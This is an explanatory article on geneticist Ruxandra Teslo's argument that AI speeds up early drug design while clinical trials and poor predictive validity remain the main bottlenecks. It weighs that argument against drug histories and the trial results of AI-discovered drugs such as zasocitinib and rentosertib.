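# Ruxandra Teslo's assessment of AI drug discovery: what it can and cannot speed up

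## Teslo's claim and the steps of drug development

Drug development is the long process of turning an idea about a disease into a medicine doctors may prescribe. Most candidate drugs fail, often after years of work. Machine learning has raised hopes of making the process faster and cheaper. Software can propose new molecules and predict the shapes of proteins, and companies use it to decide which molecules to make. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who writes about science policy, accepts that AI speeds up this early work. But she argues that the larger obstacles are that researchers are bad at predicting what will work in people and that trials in people are slow and expensive.

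Teslo holds a PhD in genomics from Cambridge and is a fellow at the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy. She co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for more, faster and more informative trials. In *Why clinical trials are broken & how to fix them*, Siebe (2026) calls her arguably the project's driving force. Teslo makes her case about AI in four pieces. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published *Biotech's Lost Archive* on 11 August 2025, and she published *What will it take for AI to change drug discovery?* in her newsletter late that year. The online magazine Asimov Press published *Clinic-in-the-Loop* and *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, both dated 2026.

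### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug should act on. Researchers choose it because evidence, such as human genetics or an experiment in mice, suggests that blocking or boosting it would change the course of a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to the target. They may screen a large library of compounds for "hits", then design, make and test variants until they have a "lead" worth developing. Jack Scannell, a former pharmaceutical analyst who now runs a biotech company, told Pablo Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that chemists in the early days optimised for potency first, which left their compounds with other defects that they could no longer fix.

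Researchers next test leads in cells and animals for signs of benefit and toxicity. These tests and all earlier steps count as preclinical work. Teslo writes in her Institute for Progress essay that US start-ups take several years from their founding to reach a first human trial, while Chinese start-ups reportedly get there within 18 months.

Before first testing a drug in humans, a US company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. The file covers manufacturing plans, toxicology results from animals and the protocol for the first trials. As the drug advances, the company adds new data and most of its exchanges with the FDA, and the file eventually becomes the application for approval. Teslo notes in the same essay that by then it is often 10,000 to 20,000 pages long.

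Three phases of human trials come between the IND and that final application. The table gives the FDA's description of them, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* relayed it in November 2026. The last column gives other estimates of the pass rate, from the economics publication ProMarket for Phases I and II and from Teslo for Phase III.

| Phase | People | Question | Length | Share that moves on (FDA) | Share that moves on (other estimates) |
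|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% | About half |
| II | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | About 40% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 57.8% |

The columns give very different success rates for Phase III. Multiplying the FDA's rates together implies that only 6 or 7 percent of drugs entering trials pass all three phases. The other estimates give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.578, or 11.6 percent, before the FDA's review removes a few more. Teslo puts overall success at about 10 percent, which fits the second set much better. Scannell likewise puts the failure rate in human trials at around 90 percent of projects.

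At the top of the FDA's ranges, the three phases together take somewhat less than seven years. That total excludes the FDA's final review, and presumably also the time spent preparing each trial and waiting between phases. Better molecules would do little to shorten any of these.

### Why the success rate matters so much

If a share *p* of the drugs entering trials wins approval, developers must start 1/*p* drugs for each success. Raising the approval rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts that number from ten to five, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent only cuts it from 2 to about 1.7. The industry's approval rate is at the low end of the scale, where small improvements reduce the number most.

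With the second set of pass rates, five of the ten drugs reach Phase II, two reach Phase III and about one reaches patients. The price of that one drug includes the cost of the nine failures, and a failure in Phase III costs the most because it comes after all the other spending.

A rough calculation compares the value of cheaper laboratory work with that of a higher success rate in trials. In *The case for clinical trial abundance*, the trial project's 2024 founding essay, Chertman and Teslo (writing as Tesloianu) suggest that trials may account for about 60 percent of development costs, though they warn that the right way to calculate such costs is controversial. If that figure is right, preclinical work that cost nothing would make an approved drug at most 40 percent cheaper. Doubling the success rate would save a little less than half, because more drugs would reach the expensive last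 phase of trials. So AI that only produces candidates faster is worth less than AI that produces candidates more likely to work, even before considering how long the trials take.

A higher success rate doesn't by itself shorten a trial. Teslo distinguishes the chance that a drug proves safe and effective from the time a human trial takes once it has begun. She thinks Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, confused the two when he speculated that better drugs might lead to one-year trials.

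### Eroom's Law

In 2012 Scannell and his co-authors named the drug industry's long decline in productivity Eroom's Law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's Law, the rule that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. From 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Over sixty years that is a fall by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 100, which agrees with the fall Scannell reports in his essay for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*.

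Over the same decades, DNA sequencing, protein structure analysis and computational drug design all became far more efficient, but approvals per dollar still fell. According to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, whenever someone announces that AI is about to revolutionise the industry, Scannell likes to joke that drugs must cost a hundred times more than in 1950 because "our computers have slowed down." Anyone who expects AI to raise productivity has to explain why it will succeed where earlier advances in laboratory technology didn't.

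Teslo says the trend has held since the 1950s, but Scannell himself told Lubroth that the number of drugs per dollar fell until about 2010 and has been roughly flat since.

The 2012 paper gave four causes. New drugs have to beat an ever-improving stock of cheap old ones, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators have grown more cautious since the thalidomide disaster, though he now thinks they mostly reflect public expectations. When returns were high, companies got used to responding to problems by spending more money and adding staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and high-throughput screening (automated testing of huge numbers of compounds) would raise the odds that a molecule works in people.

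The paper's argument for this last cause relied on the claim that clinical success rates had stayed about constant for fifty years. Siebe checked the supporting reference and found that it compares only two six-year periods, 1993–1998 and 1999–2004. The claim may still be true, but the reference covers too little time to support it.

### Predictive validity

Scannell's later work focuses on the gap between laboratory models and patients. Nearly every drug that fails in people presumably did well in mice and cell lines first. He uses "predictive validity" to mean how well a result in a preclinical model predicts the result in patients. He expresses it as a correlation between the model's output and the clinical outcome. At 0, the model provides no information about patients, and at 1, it ranks candidates perfectly.

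Small differences in model quality matter a surprising amount. Lubroth summarized the main result to Scannell by saying that raising the correlation by about 0.1 can offset a hundredfold difference in the number of compounds screened. Scannell broadly agreed and added that many people in the industry still don't appreciate this.

The formula he uses for each step of development shows part of the reason. The chance that a candidate passes a test is

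P(pass) = P(good) × true positive rate + P(bad) × false positive rate

Here "good" means that the drug would work in patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, and that an animal test passes 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. It lets through 8 good drugs and 198 bad ones, so under 4 percent of the drugs entering trials will work. Screening ten times as many candidates with the same test would send ten times as many drugs into trials, but the same share would work. Because good drugs are rare, that share depends heavily on how many bad ones the test passes. A better test that passes only 10 percent of the bad candidates lets through 8 good drugs and 99 bad ones, which nearly doubles the success rate without any additional screening.

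Scannell thinks companies don't invest more in valid disease models, despite their value, mostly because of incentives. A company that builds a better model may lose its advantage once it publishes early trial data, because competitors can then see the target and make their own drug against it without paying for the model. Academics get little credit for checking whether a mouse model resembles the human disease. Scientists inside companies rarely admit that their own models are poor, since doing so could end their programmes. He argues that standard financial models make things worse because they treat success at each phase as statistically independent of success at the next, and so can't put a price on a better early decision. These problems predate AI, and a more powerful algorithm doesn't remove any of them.

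### What Teslo expects of AI

Teslo works from the same diagnosis, and she and Scannell co-wrote an essay in 2025 calling for more human trials. But Scannell talks mostly about bad models and the bad decisions that follow from them, while Teslo, in Century of Bio's summary, sees the cost of clinical development as the main driver of Eroom's Law and policy as probably the most effective way to address it.

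In her newsletter essay of late 2025, Teslo sorts the tasks of drug development by how well they suit machine learning. AI helps most where data are plentiful and the goal is well defined. Predicting the folded shape of a protein, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does, meets both conditions, and designing antibodies increasingly does too. AI helps least in forecasting how a whole body will respond to a drug, partly because the relevant data are scarce. Teslo points out that most AI systems in the field learn from cell cultures and animals, which capture human biology only imperfectly. The missing data come from trials in people, so those trials would have to be run before a model could be trained to make trials unnecessary.

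Teslo expects AI to help with running trials only "at the margins", by drafting submissions, choosing sites, matching patients to studies and handling data. She seems to have been more optimistic in August 2025, when she wrote in the Institute for Progress essay that AI was ready to "revolutionize drug development" through tasks that included drafting submissions and optimising trial protocols, provided that developers could train it on good regulatory data. To supply that data, she proposed buying 100 dossiers from bankrupt biotech companies for about $2.5 million. In the essay's best example, a manager at Novo Nordisk said that the company had cut the time it took to write a clinical study report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. That is a huge improvement in one task, but 12 weeks is less than 4 percent of the six years or more that the three trial phases can take at the top of the FDA's ranges.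 The saving is still valuable, because the same manager estimated that each day of earlier sales was worth around $15 million.

One of Teslo's two warnings is that AI may flood trials with weak hypotheses. When candidates become cheap to produce but the tests that filter them don't change, more drugs compete for the same patients and trial sites, and most still fail. This may already be happening in cancer research. Scannell told Lubroth that high US prices have drawn so much money into oncology that too many candidates now aim at a limited set of targets. He said failure rates have arguably risen as a result, though he hadn't seen a proper analysis.

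She also warns that enthusiasm for AI may draw money into models that don't resemble human biology. Scannell suspects this happened for much of the past decade, with companies choosing laboratory tests because they produced data conveniently for engineers. Feeding AI data from such tests, he said, "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second." He doesn't think this is inevitable. He named several firms that start from human data or take the biology seriously and then use AI to get more out of it, though he advises some of them.

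Some critics direct a version of the first warning at Teslo herself. They argue that if trials become easier to run, companies will treat biotechnology as a casino and expose patients to more poor drugs instead of designing better ones. Teslo replies that trials can help improve a drug's odds of success as well as reveal them. From a small early study that closely measures what a drug does in the body, researchers can learn why it failed and how to redesign it. She calls these learning trials, as distinct from validation trials, the large late studies whose main job is to confirm that a drug works. However, her reply depends on the kind of trial. Researchers learn little from testing a weak hypothesis in a study that records little more than pass or fail, and the critics would be right if easier trials led to many more studies like that.

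Teslo calls herself optimistic that AI will design better drug candidates, and she wants trial reform to complement it. In the founding essay of her project, Chertman and Tesloianu argued that if AI speeds up preclinical research, trials become an even tighter bottleneck and discoveries pile up waiting to be tested. She wants lighter approval procedures for small early trials, so that the people building AI models get human data sooner. For large late trials, she wants more well-tested surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that can stand in for outcomes such as a fracture or a death, so that a company doesn't have to wait years to learn whether its drug works.

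## Evidence from the histories of particular drugs: what better molecule design can shorten

AI's effect on early drug work is easiest to see in the design of proteins, especially antibodies. The immune system uses antibodies to bind foreign molecules, and many modern medicines are antibodies too. To judge how much time the new design tools could save, Teslo examines which steps took the most time in developing existing cancer treatments.

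### How software designs an antibody

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can bind. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It learned from structures measured in the laboratory, and it compares related proteins across species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch when the protein folds. The predictions are good enough to help find drugs. In *AI for Bio*, Constantin describes a test in which about half the molecules that software picked as likely binders did bind, whether the software used a measured structure or AlphaFold's prediction. But screening against the predicted shapes missed many molecules already known to bind.

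To design a new protein, researchers work backwards from shape to sequence, usually in the three steps that *Annealed Co-Generation* (2026) lists. A generator such as RFdiffusion starts from random positions and refines them into a backbone that fits the target. A second program proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold or a similar program then predicts the sequence's shape, and researchers keep the designs whose predicted shape matches the intended one. Errors build up from one program to the next, so researchers still have to make and test the surviving designs.

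Antibodies were a hard case because they grip their targets with flexible loops, which AlphaFold struggled to predict. Newer models handle the loops better, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *What will be the first AI-designed drug?* As recently as early 2025, fewer than one design in a thousand typically worked, by the figure in Pharma Focus Europe's *Chai Discovery Unveils Chai-2 Breakthrough* (2025). Then several groups improved on that within months:

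| System | Developer | Designs tested per target | Designs that bound | Targets with at least one binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | Chai Discovery | Up to 20 | 16% | Almost half of about 50 |
| RFantibody | Baker Lab, University of Washington | 9,000 or more | 1–2% | – |
| JAM-2 | Nabla Bio | 45–100 | 39% | – |
| Latent-X2 | Latent Labs | 4–24 | – | 9 of 18 |

The Chai-2 figures come mainly from *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, which also reports that going from design to laboratory result took under two weeks. The RFantibody and JAM-2 rates come from inventcures' *Antibodies from Thin Air*, and the JAM-2 rate is for a simplified, single-domain type of antibody. RFantibody's rate is low, but the Baker Lab used it to design complete binding regions with both of an antibody's chains. The Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* (2025)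 describes this as a first. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports that Latent-X2's antibodies also provoked little immune reaction in tests on human donors' cells. This matters because a patient's immune system can attack a protein drug.

Some targets are much harder than others, which an average hit rate doesn't show. If every target were equally easy, a 16 percent hit rate would leave only about 3 percent of targets (0.84^20) without a binder after 20 designs, but Chai-2 found no binder for about half. In October 2026, *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) still described hit rates as limited and strongly dependent on the target, with laboratory testing as the scarce resource. Industry has adopted the tools anyway. Dotson (2026) reported in *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed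 antibodies reach Big Pharma* that Chai raised $400 million in July 2026 as AI-designed antibodies reached large drug companies.

### Jim Allison and CTLA-4

Teslo thinks most such gains speed up work that was already feasible, because AI needs good data, which mostly exist where researchers already knew how to measure something. Binding is a clear example. For decades scientists have obtained antibodies by immunising animals or by phage display, which searches huge libraries of antibody fragments for ones that bind to a target.

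Others in the field partly agree. Ring (2025), in *AI Drug Discovery*, argues that large companies could already make sophisticated antibodies and that AI mostly helps the "underdogs". Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, says that BindCraft, a popular program for designing binders, reduces work without adding new abilities. Before BindCraft, the best method was to generate hundreds of thousands of random candidates and use AlphaFold to pick out the promising ones. But he considers a reduction on that scale transformative in itself.

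In a thought experiment, Teslo imagines that Jim Allison, the immunologist whose research led to ipilimumab, had today's AI antibody tools in the 1980s. Ipilimumab was the first cancer drug to release the immune system's brakes. Teslo estimates that immunotherapy would have arrived perhaps only a year sooner, because the slow part was learning which immune pathways to block.

The history mostly supports her view. Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, a protein on the surface of T cells, the immune cells that kill infected and cancerous cells. French researchers found the gene for CTLA-4 in 1987 without knowing what the protein did, and for some years many immunologists thought it activated T cells. In the mid-1990s, Allison's laboratory and Jeffrey Bluestone's showed that it inhibits them. In 1996, Allison's group reported that mice rejected tumours when an antibody blocked CTLA-4. The first patients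 received ipilimumab, a human version of the antibody, around 2000, and the FDA approved it in 2011.

So researchers spent about nine of the 24 years finding out what the protein did and that blocking it might treat cancer, and about eleven on trials. Some of the four years in between went on persuading people. Allison told the Cancer History Project that after so many failed trials, people had come to think tumour immunology worked only in mice, and that he was mostly "shouting into an empty room". According to Contrary Research's *Chai Discovery*, discovering an antibody usually takes 12 to 24 months, but four to eight weeks with Chai's software. On those figures, AI would have saved one or two years in making the drug, which is close to Teslo's estimate. A good antibody did not guarantee success either. In 2008 Pfizer stopped a large melanoma trial of its own antibody against CTLA-4 because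 patients did no better on it than on chemotherapy.

Her estimate may still be too low. Immunologists used blocking antibodies to help work out what CTLA-4 did before anyone used them as drugs. If a laboratory in 1988 could have designed a blocking antibody for any T cell surface protein within weeks, someone might have discovered earlier that CTLA-4 restrains T cells. The mouse experiments would have taken just as long, and it's hard to say how many years faster antibody design would have saved.

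Teslo makes an exception for Nabla Bio's work on GPCRs, a large family of receptors in the cell membrane. Many pills act on GPCRs, but antibodies against them are rare, because little of the receptor sticks out of the cell and it tends to lose its shape when chemists extract it. Mahajan also singles out GPCRs as targets where phage display struggles and newer models seem to succeed, although Ring counts GPCR binders among the things large companies could already make. If the tools produce antibodies against receptors that antibodies couldn't reach before, AI does more than save time. Constantin calls a model somewhat useful if it replaces manual work, and "world-changing" if it adds successful therapies nobody would otherwise have attempted. Models that design GPCR antibodies could meet the second standard, but only if the antibodies work in patients. A company that can make an antibody against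 any GPCR still has to find out which receptor to block, in which disease, and whether blocking it does more good than harm.

### CAR-T and what researchers learned from failed trials

Teslo's main example of learning in the clinic is CAR-T therapy for blood cancers. Doctors take T cells from a patient, add a gene for an artificial receptor and return the cells to the patient. The receptor contains part of an antibody, which recognises a protein on the cancer cell, and a signalling molecule called CD3ζ, which triggers the T cell to kill that cell.

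First-generation CAR-T cells killed tumour cells very well in the dish but produced no lasting responses when researchers gave them to patients in the mid-2000s. The cells might have failed to recognise the cancer inside the body, the receptor's signal might have been too weak, or something else might have gone wrong after infusion. Researchers couldn't tell from laboratory work which explanation was right.

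Small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients, narrowed them down. Researchers used quantitative PCR, which counts copies of a chosen DNA sequence, to track how many engineered cells remained in the blood. The cells were easy to find after infusion, but their numbers soon fell. Other measurements showed that they recognised and killed cancer cells but became less active over time. This fitted what immunologists already knew about T cells. Ordinary T cells need a second, "costimulatory" signal to keep working, and the earliest receptors supplied only the first.

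Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a receptor that added a second signal from a molecule called 4-1BB. In their 2011 study, they gave a leukaemia patient 150,000 CAR-T cells per kilogram, less than a hundredth of the dose in one first-generation trial. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and persisted for months. The researchers called it "unexpected" that such a low dose worked.

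In 2013 the group reported remissions in two children with a faster-growing leukaemia. The later ELIANA trial tested the treatment in children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted other drugs, and 82 percent of those treated went into complete remission. About 55 to 60 percent were alive after five years, compared with 10 to 20 percent of such patients before. ELIANA had no control group, but a gap that large is hard to explain by patient selection alone. The FDA approved the treatment, Kymriah, in 2017.

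Teslo's account makes the path from measuring a defect to repairing it look a little too direct. Laboratories had built receptors with a second signal by 1998, and Dario Campana's group had put 4-1BB into one by 2004, before most of the small trials she describes. The idea didn't come from the trials, but they showed which of several possible defects mattered in patients and, later, how well the repair worked. That was still a large contribution, because the first-generation cells had looked excellent in every test that didn't involve a patient.

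It is also hard to see how better molecule design would have helped, because the part of the receptor that recognises the cancer already worked in the first-generation cells. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Artificial intelligence is expediting the development of therapeutic immunotherapies* describes how researchers can now use small AI-designed proteins for that part.

Experimental feedback matters in the laboratory too. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that bind a protein, and received laboratory results after each round. For the muscle protein myoglobin, 10.2 percent of designs bound in the first round. The rate fell to 3.7 percent in the second, when a stricter test removed strands that stuck to other things, and rose to 33.5 percent in the third. The researchers also tried twelve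 computational scores on the third-round designs, and none could have replaced the experiments. The agents could learn from laboratory data, whereas a CAR-T designer in 2005 needed data from patients.

A reader replying to Teslo at Asimov Press called the CAR-T lesson "narrow", because researchers were refining one product until it worked. The reader offered broader cases, such as SGLT2 inhibitors, which companies developed to lower blood sugar in diabetes but which also turned out to protect the heart and kidneys. The first strong evidence for the heart benefit came in 2015 from a trial of about 7,000 people, which the manufacturers ran to show regulators that their drug did not harm the heart. Teslo's division would make this a validation trial, yet doctors learned from it that the drug had a benefit nobody had designed it to have. She may therefore underrate how much researchers can learn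 from large trials.

### Evidence from human genetics

Researchers can sometimes get evidence from people without running a trial. Elliot Hershberg, an early-stage biotech investor who writes Century of Bio, notes that drugs are about two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic data support their mechanism. For example, people born with a faulty copy of the gene for PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol, have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Before drug companies gave anyone a dose, they therefore had good reason to expect that blocking the protein would help.

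If the ordinary success rate is about 10 percent, genetic support would raise it to 20 or 30 percent, and developers would need to start only three to five drugs for each approval instead of ten. That would save far more than taking a year off antibody discovery. Genetic evidence also qualifies Teslo's argument that AI must wait for trial data, since some of the most useful human data come from people who never took a drug.

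Genetics helps more with some diseases than others. Jack Scannell told Lubroth that the molecular approach may suit single-gene diseases and viral infections but has been underwhelming in psychiatry and many complex diseases of old age. A gene variant also acts from birth, whereas a patient may start a drug at sixty, after much of the damage has happened.

### What past cases can't settle

CTLA-4 and CAR-T are both successes, which biases the comparison. For every successful drug, somebody managed to make the molecule, so making it looks easy in hindsight. Projects that researchers abandoned because they couldn't make a usable molecule rarely become famous, and better design tools would have helped those projects most.

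Broader data support Teslo's view that design is seldom the main problem, at least among drugs that reach trials. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* cites a study of 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, of which 54 percent failed, and concludes that drugs fail mainly because they don't work well enough. A drug may not work because its target was wrong, but also because side effects keep the dose too low, a problem that a better molecule might avoid.

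A deeper problem with the thought experiment is that it gives Allison one new tool and leaves everything else in the 1980s unchanged. Scannell relayed David Shaywitz's analogy to American factories, which gained little when they first replaced their big steam engine with one big electric motor. Large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many "AI-native" biotech firms are still at the first stage, and thinks nobody knows what the equivalent of the rebuilt factory will look like.

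AI might also take over the biological research that was slow for Allison. A speaker on the podcast Hard Drugs imagined hundreds of millions of AI scientists working out the fewest experiments that would teach us how to prevent disease. Such systems might have suspected in 1988 that CTLA-4 was a brake and proposed the decisive mouse experiment, though the eleven years of trials would have remained. Teslo's one-year estimate covers only antibody tools, so it doesn't count against the possibility that AI could speed up this earlier research.

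### What faster discovery is worth to a small company

Hershberg accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's Law, but he thinks industry totals don't reflect how small companies spend their money. He cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which puts preclinical work at about $11.8 million, or 7 percent of the out-of-pocket cost of developing a drug. A Phase III trial costs around $90 million and studies after approval around $40 million. But small companies usually sell their drug or find a partner before Phase III, and preclinical work accounts for about 30 percent of spending up to the end of Phase II. Difficult discovery projects can cost far more than the average. Small companies make roughly two-thirds of Phase I submissions, so his point applies to most new drugs.

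The 7 percent figure also appears to include only the costs of a single successful drug, not those of the failures. Suppose again that ten drugs enter trials, five reach Phase II, two reach Phase III and one wins approval. Developers then pay for preclinical work ten times ($118 million), Phase III twice ($180 million) and post-approval studies once ($40 million). Hershberg's figures imply that Phases I and II together cost about $27 million per drug, so they add between $135 million and $270 million. Preclinical work then makes up 19 to 25 percent of the total, which is about three times the 7 percent figure but well below the 40 percent that Chertman and Tesloianu's estimate implied.

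Hershberg, himself a biotech investor, expects cheaper discovery to show up first as better returns for biotech investors. Scannell is less sure they will keep the money. In the economic models he has worked on, the value of a new research technology often goes to the large companies that handle later stages, because they control the remaining bottleneck. Hershberg himself repeats an anecdote that fits this. When Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, offered a large company a promising drug, it replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. Still, large companies have spent over $1 trillion on acquisitions since 2010, so they do buy some of what small firms discover.

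### The "casino biotech" objection

Critics of Teslo's 2025 essay with Scannell fear that easier trials would turn biotechnology into a casino. Teslo answers them with the example of CAR-T, where researchers used what they learned from disappointing trials to choose a design with much better odds of success.

The critics also have a serious case. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) argues that when safety is the only barrier to entering trials, companies favour volume, and patients spend years on drugs that were never likely to work. *Consider drug efficacy before first-in-human trials* cites a trial by the Portuguese company Bial, in which a volunteer died in France in 2016. Bial's animal studies had shown only moderate benefits, and the company's summary figure left out data showing that a drug already on the market relieved pain better. Independent experts told the press that at least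 five similar drugs had already failed in people. Bial maintains that nobody could have predicted the harm and that it followed all the norms for human testing.

A stricter check on efficacy before the first human trial might well have stopped the Bial trial, but it would probably have let first-generation CAR-T through, because those cells had performed well in the laboratory. So Teslo could accept such a check and still ask for cheaper, more informative trials of the drugs that pass it. The harder question for her is how often researchers learn enough from a small trial to fix a drug. Results from ten patients can mislead by chance, and CAR-T is a single case that she chose because it worked.

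## Clinical results of drugs discovered with AI

In her main essays on AI, Teslo argues from the industry's general success rate of about 10 percent and doesn't review the results of companies built around machine learning, such as Insilico Medicine and Recursion. Those results therefore offer an independent test of her view. If she is right, drugs discovered with AI should reach clinical trials sooner than other drugs but fail in them about as often.

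The FDA has not yet approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's list, last checked in November 2026. The closest to an exception is baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill. In February 2020, scientists at the London company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing medicines that might treat COVID-19 and picked out baricitinib. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for hospitalised COVID-19 patients in May 2022. That took only 27 months, but Eli Lilly already sold the drug, and doctors knew a lot about its safety.

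### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug with the software company Schrödinger. The Japanese company Takeda agreed in December 2022 to buy it for $4 billion up front.

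The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. The team chose which compounds to make using free energy perturbation, a method that simulates the atoms of two similar molecules in the target's binding site and calculates which should bind more tightly. *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, Schrödinger's own account in Extrapolations, reports that the team assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, which would have taken over five years in the laboratory.

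The biological ideas came from genetics and another company's research, not from the software. Nimbus chose TYK2 in 2011 because genetic studies already linked it to immune diseases. The team first aimed at the enzyme's active site, which is nearly identical in three related enzymes that a safe drug should not block. It already had a candidate when Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could block TYK2 by binding to another site, so the team started again with that site. Bristol's drug, deucravacitinib, reached the market in 2022.

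Takeda ran two Phase III trials of zasocitinib in 21 countries, with 693 and 1,108 participants. Takeda (2026) reported that after 16 weeks, about 70 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 30 to 32 percent on apremilast, an older pill, and 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Serious adverse events were more common on zasocitinib (3.0 percent) than on apremilast (1.5 percent) or placebo (under 1 percent).

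A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib in 606 adults. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. The two drugs act on the same target, so the difference must come from the molecules and their doses. Takeda's programme leader, Graham Heap, told Dermatology Times that zasocitinib binds TYK2 about 1.7 million times more strongly than it binds JAK1, a related enzyme, compared with 87 times for deucravacitinib. Based on tests of volunteers' blood, his team predicted that the usual doses of zasocitinib would block the TYK2 pathway by 91 percent over a day, against 24 percent for deucravacitinib. According to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus had long argued that a more selective molecule would be safe at higher doses.

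This result is evidence against Teslo's view that better design tools mostly speed up work that was already feasible, because a better molecule worked much better in patients. It doesn't contradict her claim about targets, since Nimbus worked on one that others had already shown to matter. Still, many diseases have a known target but only a mediocre drug, and better design could help many patients with those diseases.

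### Does zasocitinib count as an AI drug?

Whether zasocitinib is evidence about AI depends on how AI is defined. Free energy perturbation calculates binding from the physics of atoms, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data. AIAIAI.FYI describes Nimbus's method as physics-based simulation combined with machine learning. Heap credits "AI assisted design" in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, and BioSpace called the drug "designed with AI". But Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that he wouldn't call a compound from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

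Tummino's reluctance is informative because a biotech company would normally benefit from the label. His chief executive, Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, thinks what finally matters is whether the tools expose failures earlier and move the right molecules forward, not which of the competing labels applies. That is sensible for a company choosing its tools, but anyone calculating a success rate still has to decide which drugs to count.

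Patents don't always show whether a drug was discovered with AI, because a patent on a drug compound need not describe how the inventors found it, as IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) explains. The researchers whose study it discusses therefore began with companies that market themselves as AI drug developers. This method would count a molecule that one of those companies found without AI, and miss an AI-designed molecule from a large drug company that didn't advertise its use of AI.

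### Rentosertib: a target that software picked

Rentosertib is a better test of Teslo's view because Insilico used AI to choose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Current drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico's software ranked possible targets and identified TNIK, an enzyme involved in several signalling pathways. Researchers had studied TNIK before, mainly in cancer, but a lead investigator on the later trial says nobody had linked it to fibrosis. A second program generated molecules to fit the enzyme's binding pocket. The molecule chosen blocked scarring in animals, and 78 healthy volunteers tolerated it in a Phase I trial.

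In the Phase IIa trial, Insilico assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main purpose was to check safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* compares the rise with about 80 mL, the threshold for a change that matters to patients.

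However, the average for each of the four groups comes from only about 18 people. In the trial paper (Xu et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025), the 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 186 mL for the highest dose and −116 to 76 mL for placebo. The intervals overlap, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years.

Insilico nevertheless skipped a larger Phase II trial and moved to Phase III in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial should enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks, according to Respiratory Therapy. The trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

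### Drugs that failed

REC-994 was for a long time Recursion's leading programme. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease that causes clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. The company's founders took human blood vessel cells and switched off a gene whose loss causes the disease. They then treated the cells with about 2,100 known compounds and used image analysis software to find the compounds that made the cells look healthy again. REC-994 was one of these, so AI found a new use for an old molecule but didn't design it.

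In a Phase II trial, Recursion gave 62 patients one of two doses of the drug or a placebo for a year. The drug appeared safe, and brain scans suggested that lesions were smaller on the higher dose. This apparent effect disappeared with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Santoro (2026), who writes about the economics of AI drug discovery, counts this among the field's main setbacks.

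BenevolentAI used its software to search the scientific literature and biological databases for links between proteins and diseases. It chose a family of receptors involved in itch and inflammation as the target for an eczema cream, BEN-2293. In 2023 the company reported that the cream was safe in a Phase IIa trial of 91 patients but reduced neither itch nor inflammation more than placebo did. BenevolentAI then cut about half its staff.

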